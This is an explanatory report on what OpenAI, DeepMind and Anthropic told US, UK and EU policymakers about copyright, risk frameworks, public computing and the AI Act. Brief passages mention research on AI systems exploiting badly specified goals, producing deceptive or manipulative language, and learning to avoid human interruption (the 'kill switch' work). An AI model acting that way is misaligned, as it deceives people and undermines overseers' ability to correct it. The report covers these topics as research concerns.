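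That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a book search helps readers find the book and perhaps buy it, while a program that writes articles or music can compete with the people whose work it learned from, even if it never repeats a line of theirs. Under the Supreme Court's test, which OpenAI quoted in a footnote, courts also consider what would happen to the market if everyone did the same.

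OpenAI responded by separating training from output. If a system reproduced a protected work, the owner could sue, but OpenAI thought a "well-constructed" system was unlikely to do this, because a program that memorises its examples has failed to learn from them. Website owners who disliked automated copying could block it or post a standard notice asking such programs to stay away. OpenAI also mentioned lawsuits for trespass or breach of contract, but said it had no position on whether these should be available against AI developers.

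Some writers and musicians might lose work to AI output that did not infringe copyright. OpenAI recommended helping them through taxation and redistribution, which it considered more efficient than changing copyright law. Many economists would agree, but the patent office had no power to redistribute anything, and an author who gave up the copyright claim had no assurance that Congress would pass the tax.

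OpenAI also argued that the public would benefit from systems like GPT-2, which it expected to help with translation, medical reports, computer code and much else. It warned that treating training as infringement would have "disastrous ramifications", a phrase it quoted from the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, and might drive the work to countries with looser rules. It added that a strict rule could also damage search engines, because they copy web pages too.

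In its comment, OpenAI expected courts to conclude "straightforwardly" that training was fair use, but complained of "substantial legal uncertainty" because no court had ruled on training itself. It wanted an authoritative decision in its favor. The patent office couldn't provide one, since courts decide copyright disputes, but its opinion might have some influence on lawmakers and the rest of the administration.

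OpenAI was still making the argument in 2025, when it told the US government that its models extract patterns and do not replicate works for the public to consume, according to TechSpot. That June, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that training would often be unlawful where a model could flood the market with competing works. Both judges accepted that training was transformative, but they disagreed about market harm, the issue OpenAI's comment had developed least. Neither ruling bound other judges, because both came from trial courts.

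### Advice on a voluntary framework

NIST, the agency Clark had recommended to Congress for measuring AI, asked the labs to help with its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the harm that AI systems might do. NIST (2021), which announced the framework that July, described it as "intended for voluntary use" and promised to write it in the open, with public workshops. This request was less threatening to the labs because they would be free to ignore the advice they were commenting on.

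DeepMind replied that September with *Request for Information* (2021), which has no named author but says in a footnote that the comments are DeepMind's and not Google's. The company wanted developers to look for risks at the research stage, because the way researchers frame a problem or label their data can introduce bias before there is a product to inspect.

DeepMind also told NIST that practical tests for qualities such as safety, fairness and explainability were "lacking today". Even with good tests, someone would have to judge when a system is "trustworthy enough" to use, because no system is free of risk. DeepMind left that judgement to "AI actors", the people and organisations that build and use the systems, and advised them to involve the groups most at risk. It did not suggest that a regulator should set the threshold.

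Some of its most useful advice was about safeguards that conflict. Detailed logs of what an AI system does can help explain its decisions, but they may contain personal information. DeepMind's researchers had also found that efforts to stop language models producing toxic text could make them worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. An official who knew only that filters reduced toxicity would probably have missed this.

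DeepMind also asked NIST to encourage thinking about longer-term risks. Its researchers had been studying how future language systems might exploit badly specified goals or produce deceptive and manipulative language. These were real research problems, and DeepMind had little obvious commercial reason to raise them. But DeepMind said it already did much of what it recommended, such as having a group review research proposals, training new employees in ethics and publishing work on safety tests. A framework based on these practices would have required little new from DeepMind.

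NIST published the first full draft of its AI Risk Management Framework on 17 March 2022. It asked whether the draft covered AI's risks in the right detail and would stay useful as the technology changed, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022). In a short note with no named signatory, *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft of the NIST AI* (2022), OpenAI asked only that NIST add "alignment with human values and intentions" to its guiding principles.

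OpenAI defined aligned systems as those that reliably do what humans intend. It warned that alignment failures could become a substantial risk as systems grew more powerful, and noted that NIST's draft did not list alignment among its principles. It cited its own work on training language models with human feedback, and a similar paper from Anthropic, as evidence of progress.

OpenAI's request to NIST raised an issue that few other commenters would have thought about, but was hard to act on. Human values and intentions can conflict, for instance when a user intends to defraud someone. OpenAI acknowledged that intention is complicated and that systems would have to take account of context and preferences. But it did not say whose intentions should prevail, how a company could show that its system was aligned, or who should check, so NIST could have added the word without changing what any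 developer did.

DeepMind's comments on the second draft were more practical. Alexandra Belias, DeepMind's international public policy manager, signed *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*. She wanted NIST to judge systems in the setting where people would use them. If nurses will use a device that makes medical predictions, what matters is how accurate the nurses and the device are together. A loan system might favour some groups in a way that only becomes visible over a long period, so somebody has to keep monitoring it.

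Belias also objected to a definition of safety under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment, because she thought it left out the trade-off between a system's risks and its benefits. Her objection is reasonable for a medical device, which may save far more people than it harms, but it also benefits developers, particularly those that weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

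DeepMind supported "flexible and voluntary" standards, arguing that in many areas the field was "not yet mature enough" to design suitable legal requirements. It said voluntary norms could become requirements later if needed. Clark had made a similar case to Congress for OpenAI in 2018. But by 2022 the EU was already drafting requirements, and DeepMind suggested that NIST write a profile (a version of the framework for a particular kind of system) for general-purpose AI. It hoped this would make American and European rules more compatible.

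The suggestion would have drawn attention to the kind of system DeepMind was building. But Belias also asked whose point of view NIST should write the profile from, given how many firms might be involved between the original model and the finished product. She worried that readers could misinterpret a line in the draft about the "joint responsibility" of everyone involved, and she wanted NIST to distinguish research from commercial use. Both points mattered a great deal to a research company that supplied models to others. She ended by offering to discuss the comments further in a private call.

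NIST's lists of commenters are a useful but incomplete guide to who took part. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists OpenAI and Google but neither DeepMind nor Anthropic, although DeepMind later wrote that it had given feedback on that draft. *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists DeepMind and Google but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Anthropic thus appears to have filed no written comment on either draft, though its staff could still take part in NIST's open workshops.

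### Anthropic and the shared computer

Anthropic filed a response on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give US academics publicly funded computing power and data. In May 2022, the White House and the National Science Foundation asked the public how to carry out the recommendations in a government task force's interim report. They allowed five weeks for responses and said they would consider only the first ten pages of each. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations of* (2023) collects responses from about two dozen organisations and individuals, including Anthropic, IBM, the AI company Hugging Face and the US Chamber of Commerce, but not OpenAI, DeepMind or Google.

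Three months later, on 29 September, Clark argued for the NAIRR in person before the Senate Commerce Committee. Comments on NIST's second draft were due the same day, according to MeriTalk (2022). President Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August. The law provided more than $50 billion for making computer chips in America and authorised large sums for research and education, but Congress still had to appropriate the authorised money. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, wanted the hearing to help persuade her colleagues to do so.

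Clark was the only witness from an AI company. Four of the others came from universities and one from a quantum-computing company, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024). Clark appeared as a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chair of the AI Index, and a member of the government's National AI Advisory Committee.

In his written testimony, *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*, Clark (2022) asked Congress to fund the CHIPS and Science Act in full and to spend more on tracking AI at home and abroad. He wanted Congress to build the NAIRR and connect it to testbeds where researchers and local organisations could try out AI systems and learn to assess them. He also wanted more public tools for testing AI, with a larger role for NIST.

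The first argument for the NAIRR was cost. Training one of the newest general models took hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for months, and cost from millions to tens of millions of dollars. Only a few organisations, mostly companies, could pay that much. Clark told the senators that academics had run most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, but that companies now produced the vast majority of large-scale results. The computing power used in the largest experiments had meanwhile risen more than 300,000-fold.

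That was the figure from the earlier hearings, and it was several years old by 2022. It was still a safe minimum, because even the slower growth that Sevilla and colleagues estimated would have produced about a million-fold rise in ten years.

Clark wanted universities to be close enough to the frontier to check the safety of new systems and help hold the private sector to account, though he did not expect them to overtake companies. He reported that in Canada, which already gave academics access to shared computers, applications were growing by more than 10 per cent a year and demand still exceeded supply. This was good evidence that researchers would use such a resource, but it also suggested that one computer would not meet their needs for long.

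Clark also thought a public computer would force people to make some useful decisions publicly, including which experiments deserved a large share of its capacity, who would examine the training data, and how to test the resulting systems. He referred the senators to Anthropic's response to the NAIRR request for more on testing. He wrote that most companies settled such questions in private, and that working on them in public might help to identify "smart, lightweight regulations" for more powerful models.

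The testbeds would serve local needs. An AI system that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different scanners or patients, so Clark wanted nearby universities to help adapt it. He also thought software for managing ports would work best if port employees and local researchers helped design it. He named the ports of Seattle, in Cantwell's state, and Gulfport, in Mississippi, the state of the committee's senior Republican, Roger Wicker.

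### The evidence on testing and China

Clark argued for public testing because developers do not always know what they have built. After OpenAI released GPT-3, outside users discovered that it could do some basic programming. *Gender Shades*, a study by outside researchers, had also exposed bias in commercial face-recognition systems. NIST then expanded its test of such systems to compare their performance across different groups of people.

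This was a better example than the one Clark had given Congress in 2018, of companies that fixed their products after bad publicity. This time a public agency had turned an outside discovery into a test it could run on different companies' products. Clark compared the system he wanted to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. Companies in those industries are legally required to meet many of the standards, but he did not propose that for AI. He asked the government to supply more tests, and wrote that Anthropic used every outside test it could and "can't get enough of them".

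Clark used China to make his requests seem urgent. According to AI Index figures for 2021, China produced over 60 per cent more AI publications than the United States and filed 51 per cent of the world's AI patents. American papers still received about 30 per cent of conference citations, against roughly 15 per cent for Chinese papers. Clark concluded that the two countries were, in many ways, at "roughly the same point" in AI development.

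Counts of papers and patents are a poor measure of quality, so Clark added some examples from his own field. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, while he worked there. The first public replication, PanGu, came eleven months later from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Companies in South Korea and Israel followed, as did two more Chinese labs. In 2022 a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, which Clark described as the best open-source language model then available.

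Training models that large was an achievement that took considerable engineering skill, but it does not show that China had caught up with the United States. Huawei repeated what an American lab had done almost a year earlier, and GLM-130B led only among models that anyone could download, while American companies kept many of their best ones private. South Korean and Israeli firms had done the same as Huawei, which suggests that any well-funded team could follow a published method. The Chinese results make a stronger case for his more modest request, that the government should keep track of what other countries can do.

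Clark's other example was surveillance. Chinese teams produced 58 per cent of the leading papers on re-identification, in which software recognises the same person on different security cameras. He called the technology chilling and did not want America to copy it, but he thought anyone good at it must have become fairly skilled in AI.

In a footnote on the last page of his written testimony, Clark disclosed that an Anthropic model had written the conclusion, apart from some specific language he had added and a couple of words he had changed. The conclusion thanked the committee, supported full funding and endorsed the NAIRR. At the hearing, he told the senators that he had also used an AI for the last few sentences of his spoken statement. The statement ended by describing America as still in a strong position of leadership while China closed the gap, a more optimistic view than the one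 in the body of his written testimony.

The demonstration came two months before ChatGPT's release and was effective for an audience that had mostly never used such a system. It also gave a little publicity to a company that had not yet released a product to the public.

### What the senators wanted to know

Wicker remarked on Clark's enthusiasm for the NAIRR and asked him to explain it. Clark described a big computer that would put academics on an equal footing with companies. He said Anthropic hired people from top universities partly by offering them more computers than they had there. "I don't think we should necessarily have more computers than MIT," he added, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The NAIRR would have made recruiting a little harder for Anthropic, so this was one request that did not obviously serve the company.

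John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had heard there were up to 21 standards of fairness for AI and asked how to bring them together. Clark pointed to NIST's face-recognition test, for which the agency had combined approaches from industry and academia. He wanted something similar for AI in general. When Hickenlooper later asked about immigration, Clark said 43 per cent of Anthropic's staff came from outside the United States, and that he wished the country could offer all of them a way to stay.

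Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the question most closely related to regulating technology companies. She was backing a bill that would make digital platforms share data with independent researchers, and she asked what researchers would need to judge how an AI system affected its users. Clark answered that they must be able to access the system and run tests on it. He said that companies alone should not control that access, and that the work should continue even if researchers "find uncomfortable things".

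This was Clark's firmest statement that morning about what companies should have to accept. Klobuchar's bill targeted social media platforms rather than firms like Anthropic, but Clark did not limit his answer to those platforms, and he compared their recommendation software with the models he worked on. Nobody asked whether he would support the same requirement for Anthropic.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and a leading backer of the CHIPS and Science Act, asked Clark how full funding would affect his own work. Clark told the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic had to build many of its own tests, and that more public tests would help companies as well as improve safety.

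Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, asked where AI fell short in cybersecurity. Clark replied that it was starting to find bugs in code but that people still had to check its work, as he had done before reading out what the AI had written for him. Gary Peters of Michigan asked what was holding back testing of AI for self-driving cars, and Clark said that researchers needed more computing power to simulate cities, weather and pedestrians. When Peters raised the danger from hostile hackers, Clark suggested using AI to constantly monitor and repair networks, and again asked for better information on what other countries could do.

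The hearing was mainly about keeping America ahead and securing the money that Congress had promised. Hickenlooper spoke of "guardrails" in his opening statement, but no senator asked what duties the developer of a powerful general model should have. Several senators also praised universities in their own states. The Senate Commerce Committee's published record contains written answers from four of the other witnesses to questions sent after the hearing, and none from Clark.

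### Where the labs were firmest

OpenAI's copyright comment is by far the most forceful of these documents. It has 72 footnotes, and in it OpenAI works through each part of the legal test and asks for one particular answer. OpenAI also had the most to lose on copyright, because a ruling against it could have cut off much of its training data. OpenAI said the safety of future systems could depend on the problem of alignment, but its comment to NIST on the subject has five footnotes and asks the agency to "consider" adding a principle.

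Part of the difference comes from what the agencies asked. The patent office asked for views on a legal question, and if a company that had already copied millions of documents conceded that the copying might be illegal, it would give an argument to anyone who later sued it. NIST asked for comments on a voluntary guide, which didn't call for a legal brief, and OpenAI had only six weeks to reply. Still, DeepMind sent NIST detailed advice more than once.

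Clark's testimony, at ten pages with 28 footnotes, was almost as detailed as the copyright comment, but he took firm positions on different things. He was sure that Congress should spend money on computers and tests, but tentative about what should happen when a company's system failed a test. His requests also served Anthropic's interests less directly than OpenAI's requests had served its own. Anthropic would gain from public tests and from safety research at universities, but so would its competitors, and Anthropic would lose some of its advantage in hiring.

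Clark did not ask the Senate for binding rules on companies like his own, though a hearing, unlike a consultation on a voluntary guide, left him free to do so. DeepMind did tell NIST that voluntary norms might one day become legal requirements, but Belias did not say how to tell when that should happen.

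## What did the labs tell the UK Parliament and government?

DeepMind had been discussing AI policy with British politicians for six years by the time Belias sent NIST her comments. One parliamentary committee visited its London offices in 2016 and another in 2017, and the company gave written evidence to both.

British politicians were likely to bring up DeepMind when they discussed AI, the sale of British companies or the use of patients' records. It was the country's best-known AI company, and MPs cited it as an example of British leadership in the field. MPs also worried about promising British companies being sold to American ones, and DeepMind belonged to Google. From 2015 it developed software for hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), using patients' records.

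### The Commons inquiry of 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. That month the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one.

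According to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. The witnesses included people from Microsoft, the robot maker ABB and the consultancy Deloitte, but nobody from DeepMind, which the committee visited instead.

Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's public research funders, had already told the members at their first hearing, on 24 May, that he expected "a clear need for standards and regulations" as the field developed. He compared AI with flying, which people trust because a regulator oversees it and experts investigate every accident. Stephen Muggleton, speaking for an association of AI researchers, was unhappy with the kind of system DeepMind built. He said that after AlphaGo's victory, only the human could explain what had happened,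 according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

Three members of the committee, Nicola Blackwood, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, toured DeepMind on 6 June, and the committee described the visit in a short annex to its report. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman presented the company's work, and then Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, joined them for questions. The members heard that Lee Sedol had won every game since he lost to AlphaGo. They also heard about an app to help hospitals spot acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app did not use AI. DeepMind said it was talking to other AI companies about standards and best practices. It also stressed safety, including "safe exploration", the principle that a system learning by trial and error should not try anything dangerous as it learns.

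The annex does not mention patient data. Five weeks earlier, *New Scientist* had reported that DeepMind had access to a huge number of NHS records, and national newspapers had followed up the story. The members may well have asked about it, but the annex lists only topics, whereas a public hearing would have left a transcript of the questions.

DeepMind's written evidence covered jobs, skills, ethics and weapons. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted its view that AI would make "new areas of economic activity and employment" possible, while some existing skills became less relevant. DeepMind said that one of the most important steps was to give present and future workers digital skills, particularly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The committee agreed, and told the government to publish its overdue digital strategy without delay. The committee had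 already demanded this in three earlier reports, so DeepMind was supporting an existing campaign.

DeepMind also needed skilled people for its laboratory. Muggleton told the committee that companies like DeepMind were "hoovering up quality people". The committee cited a warning in the journal *Nature* that such hiring could leave universities with too few researchers to train the next generation. More graduates would help both universities and DeepMind, but the company could still outbid universities for the best ones. Dave Coplin of Microsoft doubted that science subjects were enough and wanted schools to teach creativity and empathy as well.

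DeepMind raised concerns that AI could be used in weapons that select and kill a target without a human decision, and that this could affect global stability. The company had nothing obvious to gain by raising this. The committee quoted DeepMind, along with campaigners who wanted a human to choose every target. It then set out the government's view that existing humanitarian law was adequate, and made no recommendation.

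DeepMind's evidence also referred to its ethics board. The committee listed the board among several attempts to set ethical standards, along with a project by an engineers' institute and a study by the European Parliament. It observed that nobody seemed to know whether these groups were learning from one another. The committee did not say who sat on DeepMind's board or what the board had decided, so a reader could not tell whether it restrained the company.

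During its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so strange that commentators thought it had malfunctioned. Visitors to DeepMind heard that such moves had given human players new insights into the game. In its report, the committee used the same move to illustrate a danger, because AlphaGo could not explain it and nobody could fully work out why the program had chosen it. The committee wrote that this hardly matters in a board game, but that patients might want an explanation before accepting a machine's advice on their treatment.

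DeepMind had little visible influence on what the committee's report said about regulation. The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI. It also recommended a standing commission on AI, which would establish principles for the technology and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit it. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and members of the public, as well as scientists and industry representatives. The innovation charity Nesta and research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had proposed similar bodies. The committee's warnings about over-regulation came from the trade association techUK and from Rob Buckingham, a robotics expert who was worried about red tape for driverless cars.

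### The Lords visit of 2017

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, set up its own committee on AI in June 2017, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. Eight of its 13 members visited DeepMind on 13 September with their specialist adviser, the Cambridge computer scientist Mateja Jamnik. They met Hassabis, Suleyman and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist. DeepMind provided lunch, as Microsoft did when the committee visited its Cambridge laboratory two months later. The committee also saw start-ups and held a round table for small companies. Clement-Jones mentioned these visits and workshops alongside the formal sessions when he opened the Lords debate on the committee's report, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament.

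When the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind, the company showed it a program learning to play the arcade game Breakout. DeepMind told the committee that AI had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent, and would probably assist people at work rather than replace them. It also described its university partnerships and scholarships in Britain. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), includes a two-page note of the visit.

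That note records a concern that governments would regulate AI prematurely and hold back research. It does not attribute the concern to anyone, but the surrounding sentences report what DeepMind told its visitors. DeepMind and the visitors then discussed whether a kite mark, a British symbol for products that meet an agreed standard, could be a first step towards an "industry-led regulatory framework". DeepMind also favoured starting with voluntary standards when it advised NIST five years later.

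The peers reached a similar position, writing that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. They proposed five ethical principles on which Parliament could later base regulation. They also wanted industry to set up a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions, an idea similar to the kite mark.

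DeepMind deserves little credit for this. The committee cited the Law Society, techUK and several professors for the view that existing law was enough, or that new law should wait. One of the professors, Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey, argued that if the rules covered only AI, suppliers might stop calling their products AI. The case for waiting prevailed partly because, as the committee complained, few of the witnesses who wanted immediate action had given it a clear idea of what specific regulation to consider.

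The committee was firmer about systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. DeepMind had discussed this "black box" problem with its visitors as an important engineering challenge. The peers warned that regulators might have to ban opaque systems in significant and sensitive areas of life if companies did not make them more intelligible. A ban would have especially affected deep learning, DeepMind's specialism.

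The peers showed less interest in DeepMind's main ambition. The company told them it wanted to build the world's first general-purpose learning machine, which could adapt to any task. In their report, the peers briefly discussed superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". According to a historical appendix, many researchers still did not consider a general-purpose system feasible. Two years later, GPT-3 was general enough to show that the peers had set the subject aside too quickly.

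### Patient data and the power of large companies

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence drew most heavily on DeepMind's written evidence when discussing data. NHS records cover nearly everyone in the UK, and some go back decades, so they are extremely valuable for training medical AI. DeepMind agreed that companies should compensate the NHS for its data but added that there were "many ways to recognise and return value". For example, the Royal Free, a London NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals), helped test DeepMind's kidney app, Streams, and received five years' free use of it.

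The peers accepted that payment need not be in cash, and thought the NHS could fairly expect cheap or free access to products developed from its data. But they disliked that each trust negotiated its own deals, sometimes against a company with much more experienced negotiators, and could easily give away data for less than it was worth. Offering free software also costs a developer little once it has written the program, and a hospital that comes to depend on the software may have to pay when the free period ends. The committee asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018. It also wanted small companies to have access, and patients to know how the NHS used their data and be able to opt out.

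DeepMind also told the committee that the NHS could not spare the resources to explore what AI could do, which left doctors and nurses ill-equipped to use it. Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired the Independent Review Panel that DeepMind had created to examine its health work, said that NHS data was held in separate silos. When the committee asked him whether the NHS could make the most of AI and minimise the risks, he replied, "the short answer is no". The peers also quoted his panel's remark that the NHS was the world's largest buyer of fax machines.

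DeepMind had created the panel so that outsiders could scrutinise the company, but much of what the committee took from it concerned the failings of DeepMind's customer, the NHS. There is no reason to doubt Huppert's account of the fax machines. The committee urged the NHS to digitise its records in consistent formats by 2022. That would benefit patients, as well as any company that wanted to sell software to the NHS or train AI on its data.

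The peers had reason to be careful with DeepMind's advice on data. The Royal Free had given the company personal data on around 1.6 million patients for the Streams trial. In July 2017, two months before the peers' visit, the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with that law. The ruling was against the trust, but DeepMind said publicly that it had made mistakes too. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted when it should also have been accountable to patients and the public. During the visit, it presented the review panel as a sign of its commitment to transparency. One campaign group called the case a "fiasco" in its evidence, and another, Doteveryone, said it showed public bodies handing valuable data to private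 companies for nothing. The committee wrote that there "must be no repeat of the controversy", because the NHS could miss out on the benefits of AI if the public's trust was lost. It then recommended that the Royal Free, among others, help to write the new framework, because the trust had experience of such deals.

The committee also worried about the power of large technology companies, and its list of them began with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent. Google's searches and Android phones gave Alphabet far more data than a smaller competitor could collect. Some in the industry called such collections "data moats". IBM told the committee that competition law could deal with any abuse after it happened. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that data could not create a monopoly because a customer who gives data to one company can give the same data to another.

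That is true of a single customer, but a new search engine would need many millions of people to do it, who would have little reason to. The argument is stronger for hospital records, because the NHS can share one set of records with several developers. In its conclusion on data monopolies, the committee asked the government and the competition regulator to "review proactively" how big technology companies used their data. It did not quote DeepMind in that discussion, although DeepMind's owner was one of the companies it had in mind.

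The sale to Google also concerned the Lords committee, even though DeepMind had stressed its commitment to the UK during the visit. The Commons committee had reported a price of £400 million, and the Lords committee put it at up to £650 million. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, told the peers that such sales were a sign of success but also reinforced a sense that British investors encouraged founders to sell too early. The Lords committee welcomed foreign technology companies' investment in Britain, but it also recommended reserving part of a new £2.5 billion state investment fund for small AI companies, so that they could grow without looking for money abroad.

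### OpenAI's research in the footnotes

OpenAI appears in both committees' reports as a source of research. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, when it discussed how to engineer AI systems that operate safely. The paper's first author was Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic. In the same passage, the committee cited a BBC report that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The committee referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* again for an explanation of safe exploration, which DeepMind had mentioned.

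The Lords committee cited the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI had helped to write, to explain that AI could let criminals commit targeted email fraud on a much larger scale because they would no longer have to tailor each message by hand. The committee also recommended that funders require AI researchers to show that they had considered how others might misuse their work. It published this recommendation on 16 April 2018, two days before Clark, speaking in Congress, made a similar appeal to developers.

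A lab could therefore influence a British inquiry by publishing useful research, without sending a submission or meeting anyone. Both committees could also check published research more easily than a remark made during a visit, since any expert could read it and disagree. Anthropic did not exist at the time of these inquiries.

### Advice to ministers and officials

DeepMind's leaders also advised the government directly. Their relationship was still close in 2025, when the government announced a partnership with DeepMind that included work with the UK's AI Security Institute.

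In June 2018, two months after the Lords committee published its report, the government announced that Hassabis, the head of Britain's leading AI company, would advise its new Office for Artificial Intelligence. The peers had recommended that this office write a national policy framework for AI and coordinate the other public bodies in the field. Ministers had a good reason to ask Hassabis, since few people in Britain knew more about where the technology was heading. But his company had a strong interest in the framework's contents, and critics seldom get to see an adviser's suggestions.

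In March 2020, Hassabis attended a meeting about Covid-19 held by the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises ministers during a crisis. The official list of participants describes him as a data scientist attending in a personal capacity. DeepMind had much less at stake in the epidemic response than in AI policy. The minutes summarise the group's conclusions without attributing remarks to individuals, so they do not show what he contributed.

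In 2022 the government commissioned an independent review of how much computing power British researchers would need. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and senior research executive at Google, chaired the review. In March 2023 his panel recommended that the government build much larger public computers, including one for AI research. Clark had asked the US Senate for something similar in September 2022. Ghahramani joined DeepMind a month after the panel reported, when Google merged its own AI research group with the company. In November 2023 he testified for Google DeepMind at a public hearing on large language models held by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, which published the transcript as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

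## What did the labs ask the EU to change in its AI Act?

Both British committees had thought it too early for a general law on AI, but the EU decided to write one. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act, a set of binding rules for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments' ministers meet, then had to agree on a text. Both could rewrite the proposal first, so a company that disliked a clause had several chances to get it changed.

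OpenAI asked the EU to change the Act in 2022. Its main worry was that the EU would class GPT-3 as a high-risk system no matter how customers used it. Google and Microsoft had the same worry about their own systems.

### How the Act classified AI

The Commission wanted stricter rules for the uses of AI that could do the most harm. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, described four classes. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, including social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour). High-risk uses, in fields such as education, employment, policing and migration, made up an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Chatbots and deepfakes would come under lighter rules, mainly a duty to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Makers of spam filters and video games would have only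 voluntary codes of conduct.

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fell on its provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider would have to manage risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and make sure that the system was accurate and secure. It would confirm all this in a "conformity assessment" before sale. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, had fewer duties. (Drafts of the time called it the "user".)

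The risk classes depended on what a system was for. According to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), the Commission had said in a February 2020 policy paper that it would judge risk by sector and intended use. It kept this approach in its proposal, which listed high-risk uses in an annex. One entry covered systems "intended to be used for recruitment or selection" of people.

A list like this works well for a program that marks exams or sorts visa applications. But GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to developers four months after the Commission's policy paper, had no intended use. If lawmakers ignored such a system until somebody put it to a risky use, its maker would have no duties. If they treated it as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, its maker would have to prepare for every use on the list, even if nearly all its customers used it to write advertisements.

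### Who should answer for a CV filter?

Suppose a recruitment agency builds a CV filter on GPT-3. It sends each CV to OpenAI's computers with a description of the job and asks for a score out of ten. Nobody at the agency reads the CVs with low scores. Screening applications is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so somebody has to carry out the duties for high-risk systems. That could be the agency, which built the filter, or OpenAI, which built nearly all of the technology inside it.

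Suppose the filter gives women lower scores for engineering jobs because GPT-3 learned from text in which most engineers are men. The agency can test the filter on old applications and may notice the problem, but it has never seen the training text, and only OpenAI can repair the model. This is the best argument for putting duties on the provider of the general model. OpenAI has far more money and expertise, and could look for the fault once so that hundreds of small customers would not each have to find it.

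The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a similar warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI feared that if the Act left out general-purpose systems, the whole burden would fall on the firms that used them, and that small businesses might find it too heavy or even impossible to bear.

The best argument for putting the duties on the agency is that OpenAI may not know that the filter exists. Even if it does, it does not know which jobs the agency is filling, who applies, or whether anyone checks the rejections. The US government made much the same argument to the EU in the autumn of 2022, in an informal paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). It argued that suppliers of general-purpose AI "may have limited visibility" of what later happens to their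 systems, and that making all of them manage the risks of high-risk uses would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible.

The two arguments apply to different duties. OpenAI can document its training data and test GPT-3 for common biases without knowing about the agency, but only the agency can appoint somebody to review the rejections. That is a good reason to share the duties. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposed doing so to prevent harm and to avoid overburdening any one firm in the supply chain. However, the agency would then need information that OpenAI might regard as a trade secret, and if the filter went wrong, each could blame the other.

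### From exclusion to postponement

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose systems. According to Council meeting minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission considered it unnecessary to define them "as only high-risk use is regulated". On that reasoning, an agency that used OpenAI's system to build a CV filter would be the provider of a high-risk system, and OpenAI would only have supplied a component.

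Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021, wanted to write this into the law. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, adds an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not, by itself, trigger any of the Act's requirements. The Slovenian government reasoned that such a system has no "intended purpose" in the legal sense. Anyone who put it to a high-risk use, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider and take on all the duties. The agency would therefore have been responsible for training data it could not see, and OpenAI would have had no duty to answer its questions.

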